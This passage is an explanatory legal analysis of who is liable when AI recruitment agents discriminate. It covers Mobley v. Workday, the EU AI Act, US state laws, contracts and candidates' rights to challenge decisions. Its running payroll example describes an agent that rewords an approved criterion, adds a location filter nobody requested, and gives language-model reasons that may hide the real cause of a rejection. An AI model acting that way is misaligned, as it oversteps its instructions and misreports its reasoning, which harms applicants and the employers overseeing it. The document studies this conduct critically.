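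The applicants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege, partly by mentioning its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because the company had mentioned only that the tests existed and had not relied on them in court. But she ordered Workday to produce its own workforce and compliance reports, since it uses the same AI tools on its applicants. Lin upheld the privilege ruling on 24 June, calling Beeler's order "well-reasoned", according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

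Law firms that defend employers now advise clients to have lawyers direct their bias tests. This is a sound way to avoid disclosure, but the people who most need the results, including the vendor's customers, may never see them. Strydom concludes that an employer who wants to show its screening is fair will need its own evidence. But Houston Harbaugh warns that a company that cites favourable tests in its defence in court risks having to reveal the data behind them.

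An ordinary action log should be harder to withhold because software creates it for every applicant as part of normal business, and no lawyer chooses what goes into it. Beeler's reasoning protected the lawyers' selection of data but did not extend to raw applicant records.

The applicants' lack of records has since become one of Workday's arguments. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of them. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday said that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear the request on 9 March 2027. Workday may be right, but rejected applicants cannot tell what produced the rejection.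 A one-line log entry for each applicant would show whether the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

Even the list of employers that had enabled the AI features was disputed. Workday objected to showing applicants its general customer list, and HR Dive reported in August 2025 that an outside administrator would receive the list of employers using AI and check who could join the case.

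The EU could face a similar problem. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep logs only to the extent that the logs are "under their control". An employer whose agent runs on a vendor's servers may be unable to export the logs, even if they belong to the employer under the vendor's contract. Each company could then plausibly claim that the other controls them. An American ruling on discovery does not determine what "control" means in the AI Act. The simplest remedy is a contract that specifies who keeps the logs, for how long, and how quickly the employer can get a copy.

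### Reasons that may be wrong and logs that nobody reads

The entry for applicant 317 gives a missing job title as the reason for the rejection, but a language model wrote that reason, and Roy and colleagues found such reasons unreliable. The agent might instead have rejected the applicant because of a career break and then produced a more respectable explanation.

An investigator can test whether a job title led to a rejection without relying on the agent's explanation. Suppose they run the application 20 times unchanged and 20 times with "payroll administrator" in place of "wages clerk". If the agent rejects the first version 18 times and the second version twice, the title clearly matters. If it rejects both 18 times, the cause is probably something else. The test requires the original CV, the exact instructions and the same model, which the vendor may have retired by then. An employer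 that expects disputes should run such tests while the vacancy is still open.

An accurate log is useful only if somebody reads it. Recording ten fields for each of 600 applicants produces 6,000 entries for one vacancy, not counting sourcing. Even lawyers with a strong reason to read records can fall behind. In a January 2026 order in *Mobley*, available on Justia, Lin wrote that the applicants' lawyers appeared not to have reviewed, or even downloaded, entire volumes of documents for several months after receiving them.

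Article 26(5) of the AI Act will require deployers to monitor high-risk systems, and to suspend one if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. The article does not say how often anyone must look at the logs. An employer could start by having a named person review, every week, rejections without a valid permission, decisions that recruiters reversed, and groups of applicants who failed the same criterion. In the payroll example, someone who sorted the rejections by criterion on Thursday morning would find that the agent had turned down 40 people overnight because they had never held a particular job title. That person could then reopen the applications before the interviews began.

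## Who is liable: employer, vendor or both

If nobody reopens those 40 applications, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to decide whom to sue. The obvious choice is the employer, which stays liable for discrimination when it hands its hiring to somebody else. This has been settled in the United States for decades. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court noted that an employer could not avoid its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to "corporate shells". Other countries have similar rules. Strydom explains that New Zealand's Human Rights Act treats an agent's act as the principal's too, unless the principal never authorised it.

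It is less clear whether the applicant can also sue the vendor. The main federal statutes on job discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and a software company that never hires the applicant seems to be neither. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on whether a vendor can be treated as one. The rulings so far cover who may be sued, under which laws and by how large a group. The applicants have not proved that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

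### How a software company can count as an employer

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and that all of them rejected him. He sued Workday in February 2023, and the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024) reports that, among other gaps, the court found Mobley had not alleged whether the tools screened people using the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. Much of the case since then has been about that question.

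Mobley tried again, arguing that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an indirect employer. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), so she did not need to consider the indirect employer theory. The federal statutes on race and sex, age, and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that a company becomes such an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as deciding which applicants to reject and which to interview. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated this function to its software, so Workday could be liable in its own right.

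Workday objected that it only supplies software. Lin responded by citing an older case in which an appeals court held a benefits administrator liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

Lin also explained which software companies would not be agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the company whose email service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, were different because they used AI to recommend some applicants and reject others.

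In the payroll example, applicants over 40 passed the agent's screening at 0.57 times the rate of younger applicants. If the whole gap came from the employer's rule that a payroll qualification must be less than ten years old, the vendor's role would resemble that of a spreadsheet maker, and only the employer would be liable. Both companies could be liable if the gap came from how the agent judged applicants who met the rule, though rejected applicants would receive the same email in either case.

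At the hearing, Lin gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical case. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out every graduate of a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. The lawyer accepted that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew what was happening. Without agent liability, then, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought the word "agent" was in the statutes to close this gap.

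The example is persuasive, but it applies less well to Mobley's own case. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. His disparate-impact claims survived. Those do not require intent, so an employer can be liable even if it did not know the tool was discriminating. A better reason for vendor liability in such cases is that one employer may have too few applicants to reveal a pattern. If a tool passes four of ten older applicants and six of ten younger ones, the difference could easily be chance. If it passes 400 of 1,000 older applicants and 600 of 1,000 younger ones across a hundred employers, chance is not a plausible explanation.

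Lin inferred a possible disparity from the number and timing of Mobley's rejections. Mobley applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. This was enough for a complaint, which only has to be plausible, but it would be weak proof at trial. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) gives figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that average rate, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. For someone applying for competitive jobs, with a 2% chance at each, the probability rises to 13%. With so many people applying, thousands must have had long runs of rejections without any software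 treating them unfairly.

### Whether an agent that finds candidates is an employment agency

Lin rejected the employment-agency theory and did not let Mobley amend it. The statutes define an employment agency as anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, "to procure employees for an employer". Lin read "procure" as finding candidates, which does not include screening people who have already applied. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday's software only after he had decided to apply.

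Sourcing agents find people for employers. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant searches profiles and writes to the people it selects, and DINQ's TalentScout returns lists of candidates who have never heard of the vacancy. Both vendors do this as a regular part of their business. On Lin's reading of "procure", such a vendor has a good chance of being an employment agency.

A vendor could reply that the recruiter does the finding and the software is only a directory. That argument is convincing for a keyword search, where the recruiter types the query and reads the results, but much less so for an agent that writes its own queries, discards some of them and chooses whom to message. Lin's refusal to distinguish software from people also counts against the vendor, although she was discussing agents of employers. None of the rulings in *Mobley* settles the question.

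A vendor that counted as an employment agency would have a different duty. It would break the law if it failed or refused to refer somebody to an employer on a prohibited ground such as race. This duty would suit the 4,920 people whom the payroll agent considered but never messaged, because it is hard to say that the employer refused to hire people who never applied. But it might not help them much. Workday argued that the statutes on race and disability do not allow disparate-impact claims against employment agencies, and Lin did not need to decide whether that was right. If Workday is right, somebody whom a sourcing agent passed over would have to prove intent, which is very hard when the choice came from a language model.

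Workday's products have moved towards sourcing since Mobley sued. Fetch, one of the features now in dispute, shows recruiters with a new vacancy people who applied for other jobs but not for that one. *Mobley* is unlikely to settle how the law treats these people, because the employment-agency theory is no longer part of the case.

### Who can join the age claim

On 16 May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants to join his age claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). People have to sign up to join a collective action like this one, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. The standard for preliminary certification is low, roughly whether the applicants have plausibly alleged that they are in the same position. Certification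 only leads the court to send notices to people who might want to join.

The collective is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Under Lin's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. That result must then have reached the employer, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

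Workday replied that its software does not recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. One of the tools in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them and gives the employer a label of "strong", "good", "fair", "low", "pending" or "unable to score". Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations", and that an applicant labelled "low" could well count as having been denied one.

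Workday also argued that its AI cannot reject anyone without some action by the employer. Lin held that this would not defeat the claim even if true. Mobley argues that the software takes part in the decision, which it can do without making the final choice. If a recruiter opens only the applications labelled "strong" and "good", a person still decides whom to interview, but an older applicant whom the tool unfairly labelled "low" never had an equal chance.

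Applicants do not have to show that they would have got the job. Their injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which is enough to ask a court to stop the practice. A plainly unqualified applicant could therefore belong to the collective but might have no right to damages. Lin left the two sides to work out whether a "fair" or even "good" rating counts as a denied recommendation.

The collective excludes people whom Workday's platform screened only on criteria "specifically selected by the employer alone." Lin wrote that, for these people, Workday is no different from a spreadsheet. She added that Workday could later try to prove that its AI merely implements what employers want.

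Recruitment agents make this exclusion harder to apply. When an intake agent proposes a list of qualifications and the recruiter approves it, the employer has selected the criteria, but with the agent's help. The applicant's case against the vendor would be even stronger if the agent had reworded an approved criterion, as when the payroll agent turned "payroll experience" into a particular job title. The exclusion also gives vendors a reason to make customers choose every setting themselves. That would be an improvement if customers thought about each choice, but it would be bad for everyone except the vendor if they just accepted the defaults.

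Workday warned that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period, and that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin did not consider the scale of the alleged discrimination a reason not to notify them. Elletson (2025), in *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias*, reported that Lin refused that July to remove a group of workers from the collective. A little over 15,000 people eventually joined.

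The age claim depends on whether the age discrimination statute lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts, covering other parts of the country, have held that only employees can bring them. Lin disagrees. Workday asked to appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Lin refused in July 2026 because an immediate appeal would not move the case forward. Workday can raise the point again after a judgment. If the Ninth Circuit sided with the other two courts, the age claim, which is the largest part of the case, would fail regardless of the software's effect on older applicants. The race and disability claims would survive because they rest on other statutes.

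### Liability under California law

The applicants later added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the act could not protect people who lived in other states and applied for jobs there. According to Law360, Lin called this argument "odd" at a hearing on 15 June 2026 because it seemed to imply that Workday was subject to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world.

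She ruled against Workday a week later, on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The applicants alleged that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools at its Californian headquarters, and that the screening and rejection of their applications took place there. If so, the conduct they are complaining about occurred in California, so where they live does not matter.

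The more important part of the ruling for other vendors is Lin's rejection of Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, in which California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that the act regulates. An applicant can therefore sue a vendor under California law without first winning against an employer. This helps people who applied to dozens of companies and suspect the vendor those companies shared.

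Lin also let one applicant, Jill Hughes, continue with a disability claim. HR Dive reports that Hughes alleges discrimination because of asthma and a history of cancer. She argues that software can infer illness from proxies, such as medical leave or a pattern of absence that looks like treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example. A tool could penalise such gaps even if its data had no health field, so leaving that field out would not be much of a defence.

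Workday won two smaller points. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an ordinary employer because it uses the same tools on its own applicants. Both went beyond the amendments she had allowed, so she did not rule on the merits of either.

### Workday's defence

On 14 September 2026 the applicants asked to turn the case into a class action, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin the same day to break up the age collective. In its filing on the class, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", Bot Mutiny reports.

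Workday has a serious argument that a court could judge only job by job whether it had acted as the employer's agent, because recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. The applicants challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, Fetch, and Spotlight, which measures how well an application matches a vacancy. According to Workday, two different companies built these features and trained them on different data. Spotlight and Fetch come from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, after the case had begun. Workday also says that each customer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. An employer can enable a feature and then ignore it.

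Workday also says that its technology considers job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they do not harm protected groups. The claim about traits is a better defense against a charge of intentional discrimination than against one of disparate impact, because a neutral qualification can still exclude one group more than another. Outsiders cannot easily assess the claim about testing while Workday keeps the tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential as legal advice.

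Workday's strongest argument is that its customers behave differently from one another, and a label did no harm if the recruiter never looked at it. Holding a vendor liable for what customers do with its output could also push it to police them, which would require looking at applicants' files that its contracts prohibit it from freely accessing. But if the fault lies in the model, only the vendor can correct it for everyone. Employers who buy the same model cannot retrain it, and most cannot see how it treats applicants elsewhere.

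How far recruiters follow such labels is a factual question, and studies of people working with AI recommendations have produced mixed results. Workday points out that applicants described the same outcomes whether or not an employer had enabled a disputed feature. This is limited evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have already been rejected. It would be more useful to compare how often older and younger applicants got through at employers that had enabled the feature and those that hadn't, but the applicants' declarations don't show those rates. The applicants' evidence has a gap too, since Workday says their own expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the outcomes.

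Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, but few people will sue a large software company in federal court over one lost job. If she keeps it together and certifies the classes, the applicants will still have to prove that the tools had a disparate impact. Her decision will not clear the employers who used the tools. Mobley chose not to sue them, and an agent's liability does not replace that of the company that appointed it.

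### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the provider and the deployer of a system, so a regulator does not have to work out whether a vendor resembles an employer. The provider, normally the vendor, places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is normally the employer. The Act's high-risk category includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates.

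| Stage | Provider, usually the vendor | Deployer, usually the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Manage risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation | None |
| Before use | Assess whether the system meets the requirements, register it, write instructions | Tell workers and their representatives if the system will be used on them |
| Data | Make sure that training and test data are relevant and sufficiently representative | Do the same for input data under its control |
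| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people with enough authority |
| In use | Monitor performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor, stop if there is a serious risk and tell the provider |

Vendors of recruitment systems carry out the assessment themselves, which is cheaper than using an outside body, but an employer should not treat the resulting CE mark as an independent finding that the software is fair.

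A vendor that builds its agent on another company's language model is still the provider of the agent, and cannot excuse non-compliance to a regulator by saying that another company made the model. The vendor must have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply.

An employer becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. The provider's duties for that system then pass from the original provider to the employer. The original provider must normally still help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

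The last route could surprise employers. An employer that connects a general-purpose language model to its applicant tracking system and instructs it to filter applications for payroll jobs has probably given the model a new, high-risk purpose and become a provider. It must then run a risk-management system and write technical documentation. It is less clear whether a single recruiter who pastes a CV into a chatbot also becomes a provider. Regulators will need to answer that question, because most of the recruiters in the New York University interviews mentioned ChatGPT.

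Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that writes criteria or raises a pass mark should not become a provider if the vendor planned for customers to do this. The vendor would still have to answer for the system's design, and the employer for how it used the system. Under the spreadsheet comparison in *Mobley*, by contrast, the vendor is not liable if the employer alone chose the criteria.

These duties do not yet apply to recruitment systems. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027. From then, regulators will be able to fine a company that breaches them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is lower for small firms.

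The AI Act provides for fines but gives rejected applicants no claim for damages. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates for harm such as injury and property damage, not for discrimination alone. Applicants must therefore rely mainly on the GDPR and on national discrimination law, which is aimed chiefly at employers. They could still use a breach of the AI Act as evidence, for instance if an employer ignored the vendor's instructions.

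### American states and the federal retreat

In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley against Workday's motion to dismiss the case, as Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* notes. But since President Trump's April 2025 order on disparate-impact cases, applicants can no longer count on a federal investigator with the power to demand records. This loss matters more for AI than for most hiring practices, because applicants can rarely see how the software works.

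Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut have written rules about AI in hiring, which Mills (2026) describes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

| State | Status in December 2026 | Vendors | Blaming the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employment rules in force since 1 October 2025 | Can be directly liable as agents | No special clause, but use of an automated system does not excuse discrimination |
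| Illinois (HB 3773) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Rule is addressed to employers | Discriminatory effect is enough |
| Colorado (SB 26-189) | Signed on 14 May 2026, replacing the 2024 act | Covered alongside employers, by Mills's account | Unclear |
| Connecticut (SB 5) | Defence removed on 1 October 2026 | Clause is addressed to employers | Expressly no defence |

California goes furthest in extending liability to vendors. Its Civil Rights Council defines an agent to include anyone who carries out recruitment or screening on an employer's behalf, including through an automated system, and treats that agent as an employer. This fits the ruling in *Raines* and states in a regulation roughly what Lin had to infer from federal statutes. The rules also make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant sues, so an employer is in a better position if it tested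 its AI system and fixed the problems it found.

Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to bar employers from using AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. An employer therefore cannot answer a claim just by saying it did not intend the software to discriminate.

Colorado's 2024 act would have required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Mills reports that the replacement signed in May 2026 imposes the same standard. Mills may be wrong about this, because the same account says the old act took effect in February 2026, although the legislature had already postponed that date to the end of June. A company that hires in Colorado should check the new statute for its duties and starting date.

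Under Connecticut's act, an employer's use of automated employment technology is no defence to a discrimination claim. The act covers tools whose rank, score, classification or recommendation is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. The state's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but need not.

Mills calls this the strictest provision on employer liability in any state. It is certainly the plainest, but the defence it removes was always weak under federal law. The clause may be most useful before anyone sues, when an employer's lawyer can cite it to tell a manager that "the system rejected them" is not a defence. It does not help an applicant prove that the system discriminated.

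### What contracts and indemnities can do

Employers and vendors usually try to settle in their contract who will pay if an applicant sues. They mainly use an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover certain losses of the other. A vendor might promise to pay if its model discriminates, and the employer might promise to pay if its own criteria cause the problem. This split would follow the spreadsheet line fairly closely, and the two companies would have the same arguments about which of them caused the disparity.

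An indemnity is often worth less than it first appears because the contract also caps the vendor's liability. Suppose the payroll employer pays its vendor $30,000 a year, and the cap is one year's fees. If the employer then settles a claim for $365,000, as iTutorGroup did, the vendor pays $30,000 and the employer pays the other $335,000.

Without an indemnity, an American employer may recover nothing from the vendor. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an airline liable for paying women less than men had no right under federal discrimination law to make the unions that had negotiated the pay share the cost. Even with an indemnity, an employer may be unable to pass on the whole cost. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property company do so to its architect over flats that broke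 disability law, because the company would then have less reason to obey the law. That case was about buildings, and a court might treat hiring software differently.

EU data protection law makes it easier for the person harmed to get compensation. If an employer and a vendor are both responsible for the same damage from unlawful processing, Article 82 of the GDPR lets the applicant claim the full amount from either. The applicant need not work out which of them made the mistake or wait for them to settle a dispute over it. The company that pays can then recover the other's share.

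A contract between an employer and a vendor does not bind applicants, who never signed it. The employer cannot answer a rejected applicant's claim by citing a clause that makes the vendor responsible, and a vendor that counts as the employer's agent cannot avoid liability by having its customers accept all of it. When one company puts its name on another's system, the AI Act lets them reallocate some duties by contract, but someone must still perform those duties.

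An employer can get more from contract terms that help it prevent discrimination than from an indemnity. The contract could require the vendor to announce model changes in advance, share the results of bias tests and help investigate a disparity within a few days. The vendor could require customers to review the criteria before the agent applies them. Relying on an indemnity is especially risky if the vendor is a small company. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the indemnity may be worthless, and the employer will still have to answer to the people its software rejected.

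## How candidates find out and challenge what an agent did

Most people whom an agent turns down will never sue anyone, but some could get a mistake corrected just by pointing it out. Contestation is a candidate's challenge to a decision before someone able to change it. To have a real chance, the candidate must:

- know that an agent acted;
- get a reason specific enough to answer;
- reach a person with the power to change the result;
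- do all of this before the employer fills the job.

Applicant 317, the wages clerk, has ten years of payroll experience under another job title. Suppose no recruiter notices the mistaken rejection, and the employer fills the job three weeks later. The rejection email says only that the employer is going ahead with other candidates. The only hint that software sent it is that it arrived at 02:14 on a Wednesday.

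Another person, a payroll officer, never applied. She lives near the employer, but her online profile still lists the town she left two years ago, so she is among the 3,000 people the agent's location filter removed. She has received no message and does not know the vacancy exists.

### Learning that an agent was involved

Under the GDPR, an employer that makes solely automated decisions must tell applicants so when it collects their data. A privacy notice linked from the application form can do this, though few applicants will read it. An employer that counts a recruiter's glance as human review will probably not mention automated decisions.

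Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required that people who deal directly with an AI system be able to tell that it is one, unless this is obvious. This helps candidates when an agent phones them, but not when it only reads their CVs. From December 2027, employers will have to tell candidates when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

The payroll officer depends on Article 14 of the GDPR, which covers personal data that an organisation gets from a source other than the person concerned. The organisation must tell the person who it is, what kinds of data it has, where they came from and why it wants them. It must do this within a month, and no later than its first message if it uses the data to contact the person. The 80 people whom the agent messages should therefore learn all this from the first message. The payroll officer should learn it within a month, but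 only if the employer obtained her data. If the agent searched a platform's database and received only the best matches, the employer could argue that it never obtained hers.

Article 14 of the GDPR has an exception for cases where notifying people would take disproportionate effort. Employers should find it hard to invoke when software can send 5,000 messages in minutes, but someone with payroll experience might then get a notice every time any employer's agent searched for payroll staff. A page on the platform listing the employers whose agents had assessed a candidate's profile would be less of a nuisance.

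Article 14 can apply to applicants too. Manatal, one of the platforms Privacy International tested, advertises "candidate enrichment", which includes scraping public social media data to build profiles of applicants. Someone who submitted only a CV should be told about the additional data.

American applicants mostly depend on state law. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, but it has not settled what the notice must contain. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that the state proposed requiring employers to name the product, its developer and the categories of data, then withdrew the proposal on 2 June. Connecticut will start requiring a notice with similar details in October 2027. The same law firm says Colorado's replacement act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and consists mainly of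 notice and disclosure duties. That description is hard to reconcile with the reasonable-care standard that Mills described.

California's privacy act lets people ask what a company holds about them and have it corrected or deleted. HR Examiner's *Why the Eightfold lawsuit matters and doesn't* calls such rights mostly "data privacy theater", because companies that get data from elsewhere rarely have to reveal that they have it. The payroll officer faces this problem, since she would have to write to every employer within commuting distance in case one had looked at her profile.

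### Getting a reason

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of their personal data. If a decision was solely automated, they can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court held that she could demand an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

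The employer could explain the decision to the wages clerk in one sentence, by saying that the agent would have held the application for a recruiter if the CV had said "payroll administrator" instead of "wages clerk". The employer can check this by running the application again with the other title, and the clerk learns exactly what to dispute.

The credit agency had also claimed that the information was a trade secret. The Court required a company making that claim to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which must weigh the secret against the person's right to know. An employer therefore cannot dismiss a candidate's request just by saying that its vendor's model is confidential.

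If a person really made the decision, the employer does not owe this explanation. The applicant can still ask for their personal data, which probably includes the agent's notes. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data, and an agent's comments on a CV look very similar.

Article 86 of the AI Act will fill part of this gap because it also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output. An applicant significantly harmed by such a decision will be able to ask the employer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Candidates probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, because it depends on the classification of recruitment software as high-risk, which takes effect on that date. One could argue that the article has applied since 2 August 2026,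 since it lies outside the chapter whose rules the EU postponed.

### Reaching a person in time

Article 22(3) of the GDPR comes closest to giving candidates a right to challenge an agent's decision. When an employer lawfully automates a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the candidate has consented, the candidate can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The UK's new safeguards are similar and apply more widely. An EU employer whose automated rejections fit no exception is already breaking the law, so it may not offer these safeguards. The candidate must then complain to a regulator or go to court. A regulator may act too late to help someone applying for a payroll job. The Dutch authority fined Uber eight years after the earliest conduct the fine covered.

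From 1 January 2027, California will generally require businesses that automate significant decisions to let people opt out. It will encourage appeals by making an exception for businesses that let people take the decision to a human reviewer who can overturn it.

An appeal is little use if the reviewer puts the file through the same agent, which will probably reject it again. The reviewer has to read the CV and understand what the jobs on it involve, such as what a wages clerk does.

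Even a good reviewer may look at a rejection only after the job has been filled. The GDPR gives an employer one month to answer a request, and up to two more if the request is complex. If the wages clerk asks for the data the day after the rejection, the employer can meet the deadline and still reply more than a week after somebody else has got the job. The clerk might then get an apology or be considered for the next vacancy. To prevent this delay from shutting candidates out, the employer could send reasons with the rejections and leave a few of the 40 interview places open for a week.

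The payroll officer has no comparable route. Leaving her out of a search is probably not a significant enough decision for Article 22. She can correct the town on her profile, but nothing prompts her to. She can also object to the use of her data under the GDPR, but a successful objection would remove her from future searches, and she wants to appear in them. Her best hope is that the employer reads its agent's search log and notices the location filter that nobody asked for.

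### Whether a candidate profile is a consumer report

Two American job applicants are trying to get similar rights under a much older law. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which supplies hiring software to large employers, on 20 January 2026. They argue that its candidate profiles and scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that lets Americans see and correct their credit files. They need to show only that Eightfold produced such reports without following the act's procedures, not that its software is biased.

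The act covers more than credit. According to the complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), a consumer report includes information about someone's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" that a consumer reporting agency supplies for employment purposes. An agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information on people to provide such reports to others.

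If Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, employers must tell applicants in a separate document that they will obtain a report, and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must send them a copy and a description of their rights. The agency must reveal its sources on request and investigate anything the applicant disputes. Applicants would therefore see the report before being rejected, which none of the European rights guarantees.

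Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. According to the complaint, she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025, through links that contained "eightfold.ai/careers", and received no separate disclosure, copy of a report or interview. The complaint alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from other sources, gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, and keeps their data to evaluate people for other jobs. The Match Score is a scoring tool, but the same legal theory could apply to an agent that builds a profile from the open web.

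Eightfold denies the allegations. In April it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the act does not regulate software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In a July brief, it said that it does not compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). It also told the media that it does "not scrape social media and the like" (quoted in Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*).

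Whether the act applies depends largely on where the information comes from. The act excludes reports that contain only information from a company's own dealings with the person. In 2015 a federal court in California dismissed a similar claim about a LinkedIn search tool partly for this reason, because users had supplied their own job histories. To avoid that result, the plaintiffs cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which they say names LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources. They also cite 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, which said a company could be covered if it used public data or other employers' data to generate scores. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in May 2025, as FindLaw notes, though this left the statute unchanged.

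Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on the motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case roughly a month later, and Mills mentions no ruling in an account from 25 November. At this stage a court normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so even if she denies the motion, that would not prove that Eightfold gathers data as they say.

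Critics think the plaintiffs are using the wrong law. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should decide how far a developer's responsibility goes. The sourcing example gives some support to this argument. If every profile in a vendor's database were a consumer report, the payroll employer might need written permission from 5,000 strangers before its agent could look at them, and a new statute could set more workable rules. But computerised judgements about people were already a concern when Congress debated the existing law in 1970. The complaint quotes a warning from those debates about reducing a person to "impersonal 'blips'" in an "unthinking machine".

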